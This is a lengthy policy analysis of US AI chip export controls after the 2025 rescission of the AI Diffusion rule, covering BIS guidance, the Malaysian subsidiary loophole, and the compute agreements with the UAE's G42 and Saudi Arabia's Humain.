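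Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend, arguing that controls would do the most good while the gap was wide. It calculated that Huawei's newest chip delivered half as much computing power per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Heim was broadly sympathetic to the rule but thought it was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's weakness would last and kept the limits too strict. He wanted the government to monitor Chinese exports and adjust the limits in response.

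Harithas thought buyers might not have to choose between the United States and China. He expected richer second-tier governments to publicly accept the rule, use up their allocations, and start investing in modest chips of their own for particular industries. Those chips would not match Nvidia's, but in time the governments might need Nvidia less. He thought the caps would hold only while complying was less burdensome than switching and China advanced more slowly than Washington expected.

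The caps may have given other countries a reason to hedge even though BIS never enforced them. CNAS (2025) wrote in July, two months after the rule's withdrawal, that the rule had clearly signaled that the United States was willing and able to control access to computing power.

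## How the rule was withdrawn and what law applied afterwards

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would repeal the January rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule's country tiers stayed in the regulations until BIS removed them on 19 November 2026.

When an agency announces that it will repeal a rule, everyone's legal duties stay the same until it publishes a new regulation in the Federal Register. If the agency also declines to enforce the rule, companies can ignore those duties with little fear of punishment, at least while that policy lasts. For eighteen months, therefore, the regulations contained caps and licence requirements that BIS did not apply alongside older ones that it did, and exporters had to work out which were which.

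### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It wrote that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". American companies and the excluded governments had made the same complaints. BIS offered no evidence for these claims and did not discuss whether the caps would have kept chips from China.

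Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. BIS left the details of how to do this to a replacement rule but gave no date for it. President Trump announced an AI partnership with the UAE the same week. The law firm O'Melveny expected more negotiations with individual countries (*Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips*, 2025).

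### Guidance on Huawei, model training and diversion

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. They were not regulations, but they could affect whether a company broke the law, because many export offences depend on what the company knew. Knowledge includes being aware that something was highly probable, and a company can less easily plead ignorance after a public warning.

The first document concerned Chinese chips. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may buy, sell, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone violated the export regulations in connection with it. BIS presumed such a violation for Chinese chips above its performance thresholds, and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, BIS thought making these chips had probably required American licences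 that nobody had applied for. A telecoms company in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips could therefore face American penalties even if it bought nothing from the United States. BIS made an exception for anyone who obtained a chip only to test it.

O'Melveny told clients on 15 May that using these chips anywhere in the world probably violated US export controls. A day later, Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted that BIS had updated its press release. The version now online refers more mildly to "the risks of using" Chinese chips. Under either wording, BIS made Huawei a riskier choice on the same day that it dropped the caps, which critics had said would push buyers towards Huawei. This may have deterred foreign buyers only modestly, because BIS would have had to find them and be willing to punish them.

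In the second document, BIS warned companies about training AI models for customers based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that a chip supplier had to investigate further if a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer. If the supplier then knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, it needed a licence. The same test applied to cloud providers that already had chips and to Americans who supported the training. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule.

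This did not restrict most commercial training. For example, a Chinese retailer could still rent H100s in Malaysia to train a product-recommendation model. BIS had taken the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The third document listed 11 signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. They included ordering advanced chips only after October 2022, when the controls on China began, asking for delivery to a residential address, and having a website whose English version differed from those in other languages. BIS recommended that sellers look into a customer's ownership and either visit its data centres or have independent auditors do so. A seller that ignored these signs could expect a heavier penalty if its chips were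 diverted. BIS had wanted much the same checks from validated end users under the January rule, but it now relied on sellers to make them and could not withhold approval from a buyer that fell short.

### A rule that was still legally in effect

The web version of the May 2025 press release used the word "announced" for Commerce's rescission, while a PDF dated one day earlier used "initiated". The difference mattered when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses before it can take effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it.

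In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO's lawyers accepted that Commerce had only started the repeal. It had taken none of the further steps, so the tier rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. But the lawyers decided that the order not to enforce it was final, and was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

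Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. It compared the order to a memo in which the Justice Department told prosecutors to charge everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO replied that the memo had changed the government's priorities without changing anyone's legal duties, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole body of duties for every company. The distinction is narrower than it seems, because the text of the tier rule had not changed either. However, Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which suggests that it was more than an internal matter.

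GAO could not force Commerce to submit the policy, and BIS continued not to enforce the tiers. But the decision made explicit that the tiers were still in the regulations. A supplier that sold 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025, for example, would have needed a licence, because the order was above the limit for small orders. The government has five years to bring a case, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, so a later administration could in theory have pursued a supplier that sold without one until June 2030. General Prohibition 10 created a similar risk for anyone who later financed or serviced the chips. A prosecution seems unlikely, and the supplier could have argued that it had relied on BIS's announcement, but Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the tier rule.

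### What exporters had to obey

In practice, BIS went back to the licence requirements of 2022 and 2023. Companies in countries that those rules had not covered, such as Poland and India, could again buy freely. Saudi buyers were no longer subject to the country allocation but still needed licences.

| Export | Regulations as written until 19 November 2026 | What BIS enforced from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
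| 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in Poland | Licence | No licence |
| 5,000 H100s to a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence | Licence, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 |
| 5,000 H100s to a company in China | Licence | Licence |
| Weights of a closed model above the $10^{26}$ threshold to an Indian company | Licence | Probably no licence |

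Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on model weights and might bring it back in another form. But Kessler's instruction covered the whole rule, and BIS later described its policy as not enforcing the rule's new requirements. The weights control was entirely new, so BIS had suspended it under either description.

The status of the rule's licence exceptions was less certain. BIS had created them to soften a worldwide licence requirement it no longer enforced, but they were still in the regulations. A Saudi hospital that wanted 500 H100s could have claimed the exception for small orders, even though the 2023 rules had no such exception for chips of that class. BIS did not address this case in its announcement.

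### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The most serious uncertainty concerned the 2023 headquarters test, which required a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS moved this test for H100-class chips into the section that contained the new worldwide licence requirement, but left it where it was for the lower class of chips. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the tier rule, it made no exception for the headquarters test that it had moved there. Read literally, the announcement let the Malaysian subsidiary buy H100s without a licence, while sales of weaker chips to it still required one.

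On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on buying the most advanced AI chips. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS wrote that it had been asked whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement, and that "the answer is yes". It explained that its non-enforcement policy covered only buyers whose headquarters and ultimate parent were outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

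BIS added that "bona fide operators of data centers" could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide". It also referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

BIS maintained that there had never been a gap. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported an internal dispute that week among Trump administration officials over whether the government's policy had opened a loophole. Crowell & Moring called the situation an ambiguity, which the guidance resolved.

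Some evidence supports BIS. Kirkland & Ellis told clients in May 2025 that the headquarters test remained in effect, so at least one major law firm understood the announcement as BIS later explained it. The regulations also required a licence for these sales throughout, because BIS had not yet repealed the tier rule. A company that sold H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary without a licence was therefore breaking the regulations, and any gap was in enforcement. But BIS had announced without qualification that it would not enforce the rule, and it took a year to state the limits. Its relief for existing data centres also suggests it thought some operators might have obtained chips without the required licences.

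Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the number as unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands and suggested that the loophole could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But American cloud companies were also building in Malaysia, and smugglers moved chips through the country, so the increase does not show how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought.

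### The promised replacement

In spring 2025 Commerce promised a "much simpler" replacement for the tier rule, as the Reuters journalist Freifeld (2026) recalled. BIS was more cautious in the official list of planned regulations, where it said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a "more streamlined framework", according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

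This plan to repeal and replace in a single rule probably explains why the old text stayed in the regulations so long. BIS amended its regulations for other purposes in the meantime. In November 2025 BIS (2025) published a regulation suspending a different rule, on affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. In January 2026 it amended the part of the regulations that contained the worldwide licence requirement to ease its review of H200 exports to China, but left that requirement in place.

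On 26 February 2026 Commerce sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Soon afterwards, Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document showing that officials were considering making foreign countries invest in American AI data centres, or give security guarantees, as a condition of receiving 200,000 chips or more. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the rules under consideration would require companies to get permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country.

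The draft would thus have restored the worldwide licence requirement that the administration had rejected ten months earlier. The main difference was that a government could apparently have bargained for large quantities instead of facing a fixed allocation. The threshold was also much higher, since 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300s have the computing power of about 757,000 H100s, fifteen times the old country allocation. The condition on investment in American data centres had more to do with economic policy than with security, because such investment would not make chips abroad any safer from diversion.

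Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld reported that a US official told Reuters it "was always a draft and remains a draft". Commerce did not publish the text, so the details come from these press accounts, and officials could still have changed the draft.

BIS finally repealed the tiers in the November rule on remote access, which also added the licence requirement for five countries. The rule deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the list of 18 partners, the exception for small orders, the validated end-user programme for data centres and the control on model weights, according to Gayed's investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). It restored the pre-2025 licence requirements and kept the exception for companies that manufacture products containing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim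 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) did not mention the repeal in its press release about the new rule.

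## The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

On 7 May 2025, as the press reported that the administration would drop the tiers, a journalist asked President Trump whether he would ease chip restrictions on the Gulf states. "We might be doing that, yeah," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. He visited Abu Dhabi the following week and announced an AI partnership with the UAE. The January rule would have given the country a default allocation of about 50,000 H100s over three years, but officials were now discussing ten times that many chips each year.

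The partnership was a bilateral compute deal, in which the United States licenses chip exports to one country in return for commitments from its government.

### How a bilateral compute deal works

The two governments begin with a political framework, which states what each intends to do. It is not a treaty, so the Senate does not vote on it, and neither government has a practical way to make the other carry it out.

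The framework alone does not authorise any chip exports. An exporter such as Nvidia still has to apply to BIS for a licence that names the recipient and the quantity. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, for instance on security and reporting. A company that breaks them violates the export regulations, and BIS can penalise it or revoke the licence.

A licence binds companies, so BIS cannot use one to make a foreign government invest in American data centres. It can only withhold the next licence until the investment arrives. According to The Wall Street Journal, roughly this happened in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its American investments before it received chips. The UAE can also slow its investments if licences do not come. Both governments therefore have a reason to proceed in instalments, especially the United States, which loses much of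 its leverage over a chip once it is installed in Abu Dhabi.

Each deal must be negotiated and then monitored separately, whereas the tier rule had a single published set of conditions for everyone. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, a commentary for the think tank ORF America, Bean thought separate deals would demand a lot from the Commerce Department and its foreign counterparts, and would still impose significant compliance costs on American companies.

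### G42 and the Microsoft investment of 2024

The main Emirati party to the agreement is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centres and sells cloud services, partly through its subsidiary Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and American officials feared that it would pass American technology to China.

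G42 began to move away from Chinese technology before the tier rule existed. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The New York Times reported that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances, in what Microsoft described as the first binding agreement of its kind. Bean credits the Biden administration with brokering the deal.

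This was much the same bargain that Trump made a year later, with access to American technology in return for distance from China, but Microsoft kept control of the chips. The licences issued under President Biden went to Microsoft for its own data centres in the UAE. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that they covered the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. At about 5,000 TPP per A100, that was the computing power of roughly 6,800 H100s. The United States still opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf, according to The American Bazaar.

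### The framework of May 2025

The two governments announced the new framework during Trump's visit without publishing its text. According to the White House's summary, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against diversion. Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region.

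A month later, Bean wrote that it was reasonable to assume the UAE had made some promise about Chinese access, but that the details were unknown.

The framework centres on a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. When complete, it will be the largest such facility outside the United States, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. If the whole campus goes ahead, the matching commitment would require Emirati investors to help pay for five gigawatts of data centres in the United States.

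The UAE had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years, according to the White House. It is hard to tell how much of this money is new or depends on chips. When BIS later justified better treatment for the UAE, it valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but it gave no source and did not say whether the figure included pledges.

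### The promised volume and the former cap

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would receive 20% of them, or 100,000 a year. The rest would go to American companies with large AI businesses, such as Microsoft and Oracle, for their data centres in the UAE. Bean also gives the figure of 500,000 a year through 2027, describing it as a preliminary commitment by the UAE to buy the chips.

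Over the three years from 2025 to 2027, this would come to 1.5 million chips. Even if all of them were H100s, the total would be 30 times the former country allocation. The chips Nvidia was actually selling were much faster. If every chip were a GB300, at about 59,900 TPP each, the comparison would be as follows:

| Recipient, 2025–2027 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the former allocation |
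|---|---:|---:|---:|
| G42 | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 23 |
| American companies | 1,200,000 | 4.5 million | 91 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 5.7 million | 114 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because chips in approved data centres did not count against the allocation under the January rule. G42 could have applied to become a national validated end user, with a limit of 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. Its reported share under the new agreement was still about three and a half times that limit.

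American companies could have built in the UAE under the 7% limit for universal validated end users. If four of them had split the 4.5 million H100-equivalents evenly, each would have needed about 16 million worldwide to stay under the limit. So the reported volume far exceeded what the old rule would have allowed by any route.

It was also more than the UAE could have used at first. According to Hancock, the Saudi company Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so 500,000 chips would need more than 1,500 megawatts. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE had yet to open that month. At the same rough rate, five gigawatts, the planned size of the campus, would power about 1.6 million chips, close to the 1.5 million reported for the three years. Officials may have discussed the figure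 with the finished campus in mind, on a timetable that builders could not meet. The former allocation, if used entirely for GB300s, would have needed about 41 megawatts, less than 1% of the planned campus.

### The licences

Licences came more slowly than the announcement had suggested. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved billions of dollars in Nvidia sales to the UAE, after the Emiratis had made concrete plans for matching investment in the United States. The approvals covered American companies' operations and excluded G42.

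Microsoft disclosed its own licences the following month. It said that in September the Commerce Department had let it ship GB300s to the UAE with computing power equal to another 60,400 A100s. A GB300 is about 12 times as powerful as an A100 by BIS's measure, so this amounted to roughly 5,000 GB300s. Microsoft's licences may have been among those Bloomberg described.

G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The American Bazaar put the value at an estimated $1 billion and called the decision a reversal.

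Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Commerce did not publish the requirements. People familiar with the approvals declined to describe the specific security conditions (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

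G42 (2025) described the approval as a transition "from planning to deployment". The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called it a milestone in a trusted partnership, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). But the licence covered only about a third of G42's reported annual share and 7% of the country's reported annual total. Even so, 35,000 GB300s have the computing power of about 132,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the allocation the whole country would have had until 2028.

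The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. The precedent became outdated for the UAE eight months later, when BIS replaced most of this licensing.

### A standing approval in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS put much of the arrangement into its regulations (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). It moved the UAE into A:5, a group of close partners, but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips for all but a list of approved recipients.

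| Approved recipient | Chips without a licence? | Limit on quantity | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None stated | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | None stated | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None stated | None stated |
| Other companies in the UAE | Only after BIS adds them to the list | Depends on the approval | Depends on the approval |

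The rule widened the UAE's access to licence exceptions, but press reports that the country could now receive military goods and AI hardware without licences overstated the change, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). For example, an Emirati bank that wanted its own GB300s still needed a licence, and so did a state-owned company that was not on the list. Exporters also have to check who will use the chips, because every end user has to be on the list. The exemption would not apply if G42 took delivery of servers for an unlisted company.

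A company can seek approval by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The published procedure does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy, which would have helped decide on validated end users under the January rule. Skadden points out that a company added to the list will also have to make fewer filings to the US committee that reviews foreign investments, so the approval could make it easier for Emirati companies to invest in the United States.

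BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would need to apply again for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. It did not explain in the rule what this means. G42 might be able to satisfy the condition by registering in Delaware, moving its headquarters or selling a majority of its shares to Americans. These steps would have very different effects, because a company registered in Delaware could still belong to the same Emirati owners. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

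The expiry clause is also stricter than BIS's explanation of it. Under the clause, the approval lapses on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, even if G42 has become American by then. BIS could also extend the approval even if G42 has changed very little. The deadline therefore preserves some of the leverage that BIS gave up when it stopped requiring licences.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. MGX received less than G42 because it still has to apply for licences.

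### Deliveries and the position in late 2026

Neither government has published a running total of the chips that have reached the UAE, and under the July exemption outsiders cannot estimate it by adding up licences.

In October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to open that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, that phase would need some 64,000 chips, nearly twice as many as G42's November 2025 licence allowed. The July exemption removed that limit, since both G42 and OpenAI are on the list. By late 2026, the pace of construction seems to have limited the campus more than American export rules did.

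Politics in Washington could still affect the agreement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026 amid a scandal, and Hancock reported that Gulf governments worried the turmoil would make American officials more reluctant to approve exports. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called on Congress to pass new chip controls. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expected G42's existing deals to survive because they rested on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals.

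The agreements between governments probably offer G42 less protection than Soliman's remark suggests. BIS issued the July rule without prior public comment and could amend it the same way. G42's approval also lapses in April 2027 unless BIS acts.

### What each side gives, and what is public

The American side of the agreement is easier to describe because BIS must publish changes to its regulations. Most of the Emirati commitments are known only from official summaries or press reports.

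| Commitment | Given by | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500,000 chips a year | United States | Press reports of a preliminary agreement |
| Chips for G42 | United States | The quantity approved in November 2025 and the full text of the July 2026 exemption |
| Chips for American companies in the UAE | United States | The July exemption and Microsoft's own figures |
| Data centres in the United States to match those in the UAE | UAE | A White House summary, without a schedule or a list of projects |
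| Security and reporting rules | UAE and G42 | Their existence, but not the specific conditions |
| American operators at the campus | UAE | The names of the main companies, but no binding division of capacity |
| Distance from China | UAE and G42 | Reports of the 2024 equipment removal, but no terms on Chinese customers |
| G42 and Core42 to become American companies | G42 | The deadline, but no definition |

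Some secrecy about security is reasonable, since publishing details of guards and networks would help a thief. Secrecy about the terms on Chinese customers or the investment schedule is harder to justify. The January rule gave far more public detail about what approved data centres had to do.

### Would the chips serve China?

After the July rule, Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics feared G42 would rent its computing power to Chinese customers. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42's licences had been contentious inside the American government for the same reason. A former Commerce Department official told her that the new rule left no room for that debate within the administration.

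The concern about renting was well founded in July, because BIS still placed few limits on remote access. Unless a private condition or contract prevented it, G42 could lawfully have rented out chips to customers it could not lawfully have resold them to. But the headquarters test applied in the UAE (Mondaq, 2026), so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai could not simply have bought its own chips.

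The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap in November 2026. It now requires a licence if a data centre anywhere provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, as Morrison Foerster explains. That is the computing power of about 200 GB300s, a tiny fraction of the Abu Dhabi campus's total. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still approve a large Chinese customer of G42.

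Physical smuggling is probably a smaller risk at this campus than at the small data centres in earlier cases. American companies will have staff and equipment there, and tens of thousands of missing chips would be hard to hide from them. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE and described the country as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. But Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of its new country group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods.

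The July approval of the Emirati armed forces raises a different problem, because since 2022 BIS has justified chip controls largely by the danger that advanced AI would strengthen foreign militaries. The UAE is a close military partner, so an exception is understandable, but officials have given up the licence requirement that let them examine each purchase by the ministry of defence. They still require licences for the country's banks and hospitals.

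Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has rejected some of the criticism, calling commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and arguing that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Publishing the terms on Chinese customers would support his case better than a general assurance.

### Building capacity abroad

The Biden administration wanted to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and closely allied countries. A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is hard to reconcile with that aim. It would have more capacity than SemiAnalysis had projected for all of Malaysia in 2027.

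The administration replies that every gigawatt of data centre capacity in the UAE will bring another to the United States, with American companies running both. BIS wrote that its July rule would give the UAE access to chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". The United States was already short of data centre buildings and power, so some of the Emirati capacity would probably not have been built there.

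The one-to-one match is a weaker safeguard than the 7% limit it replaced. Under that limit, an American cloud company would have needed at least 13 H100-equivalents elsewhere for every one in the UAE. The matching commitment adds to American capacity only if Emirati investors finance data centres that would not otherwise be built. American technology companies were already spending heavily on their own data centres, so an Emirati investor could meet the commitment by buying into a project that was going ahead anyway.

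How much authority the United States has over chips in the UAE depends on who controls them. If Microsoft trains a model in Abu Dhabi, it is still subject to US law, and the government can restrict its activities. But if G42 owns the chips, American officials have to rely on its licence conditions and its need for future supplies. G42's reported 20% share is therefore more sensitive than the much larger American share, even though both would be in the UAE.

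### Emirati money and the president's family

The sharpest political dispute concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped found. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that four days before Trump took office in January 2025, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of the company for $500 million.

In May 2025, two weeks before the chip framework became public, World Liberty announced a second transaction. MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each unit of USD1 is worth a dollar. The issuer backs the units with dollars or government debt and earns interest on these reserves. At 4% a year, reserves of $2 billion would earn $80 million for each year the units stayed in use.

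Senator Elizabeth Warren linked the stake to the July 2026 rule. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had "secretly" bought into the Trump company, and that Trump's Commerce Department was now giving G42 chips without licences and promising MGX favourable treatment. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

In response to such criticism, the White House has said that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there is no conflict of interest. World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with the administration's decisions on chips.

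No public evidence shows that the payments changed a chip decision, and other factors could explain what the UAE received. The Biden administration had already licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres there, and the Trump administration approved the same quantity for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42. The UAE also helped the United States in its war with Iran.

The White House's reply does not resolve the conflict of interest. A trust run by the president's children may keep him out of daily business decisions, but his family still gains if the company does well. The owner of nearly half the company chaired G42 while the president's officials were deciding on its access to chips. The conflict exists even if every official decided on the merits. Because the licence conditions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether G42 received easier terms than a company without such connections would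 have.

### Data centres within range of Iran

The American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 affected the agreement by improving the UAE's standing in Washington. BIS cited the country's "key role" in the operation when it loosened the controls in July, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the new access to chips as a reward for military help.

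Data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. Amazon said in March 2026 that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. A cloud company can limit the harm by keeping copies of customers' data in other countries, but it cannot so easily replace a training cluster, which needs thousands of chips working together in one place.

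Supporters can answer that the UAE has strong air defences and close military ties with the United States, and the July rule made it easier for the country to obtain some American military equipment. Better defences would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the campus is large, fixed and easy to find. As a side effect, the 7% limit in the January rule would have kept most of an American cloud company's computing power away from any one such site. The published parts of the UAE agreement contain no similar limit.

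## The agreement with Saudi Arabia

President Trump was in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced it would drop the tier rule. That rule and the 2023 controls had treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE alike. In November 2025 the two countries' leading AI companies also received licences for the same number of chips. But by late 2026 Saudi companies still needed a licence for every advanced AI chip, while G42 in Abu Dhabi did not.

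### Humain and its chip orders

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), founded Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud services and develop AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain's board, according to TechChannel News' *US set to approve first advanced AI chip sales*. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin.

Humain announced plans with several American chip companies. Its plan with Nvidia was for up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, using several hundred thousand chips and starting with 18,000 GB300s. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain also agreed a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, for another 500 megawatts within five years, and a separate deal with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts from 2026.

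Most of these figures were targets for later years, but even the first 18,000 GB300s needed an American licence. Those chips have the computing power of about 68,000 H100s, more than the tier rule's default allocation for all of Saudi Arabia until 2028.

### Six months without a licence

In August 2025 Humain broke ground on data centres in Riyadh and Dammam. Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that each would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts of capacity. Saudi regulators had approved the purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025), but the US government had not.

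*Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, mentions China's role in the region and resistance inside the American bureaucracy as explanations for the slow progress of the Gulf deals. Amin addressed the China issue in October, saying Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

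*Buying a brain*, in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, gave a fuller account of the negotiations but did not name its sources. It said officials discussed where Humain would store the chips, who would have access to them and which network they would join. The Americans prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres and sought some oversight of how the chips operated. The Saudis accepted safeguards but rejected anything they thought compromised their "technological sovereignty". If this account is right, the Americans asked for much of what the tier rule would have required of validated end users.

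### The partnership and the licence

The crown prince visited the White House on 18 November 2025, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit devotes one sentence to the memorandum, saying that it gives the kingdom access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting American technology from foreign influence. *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (Kelley, 2025) reports that the White House had no further details.

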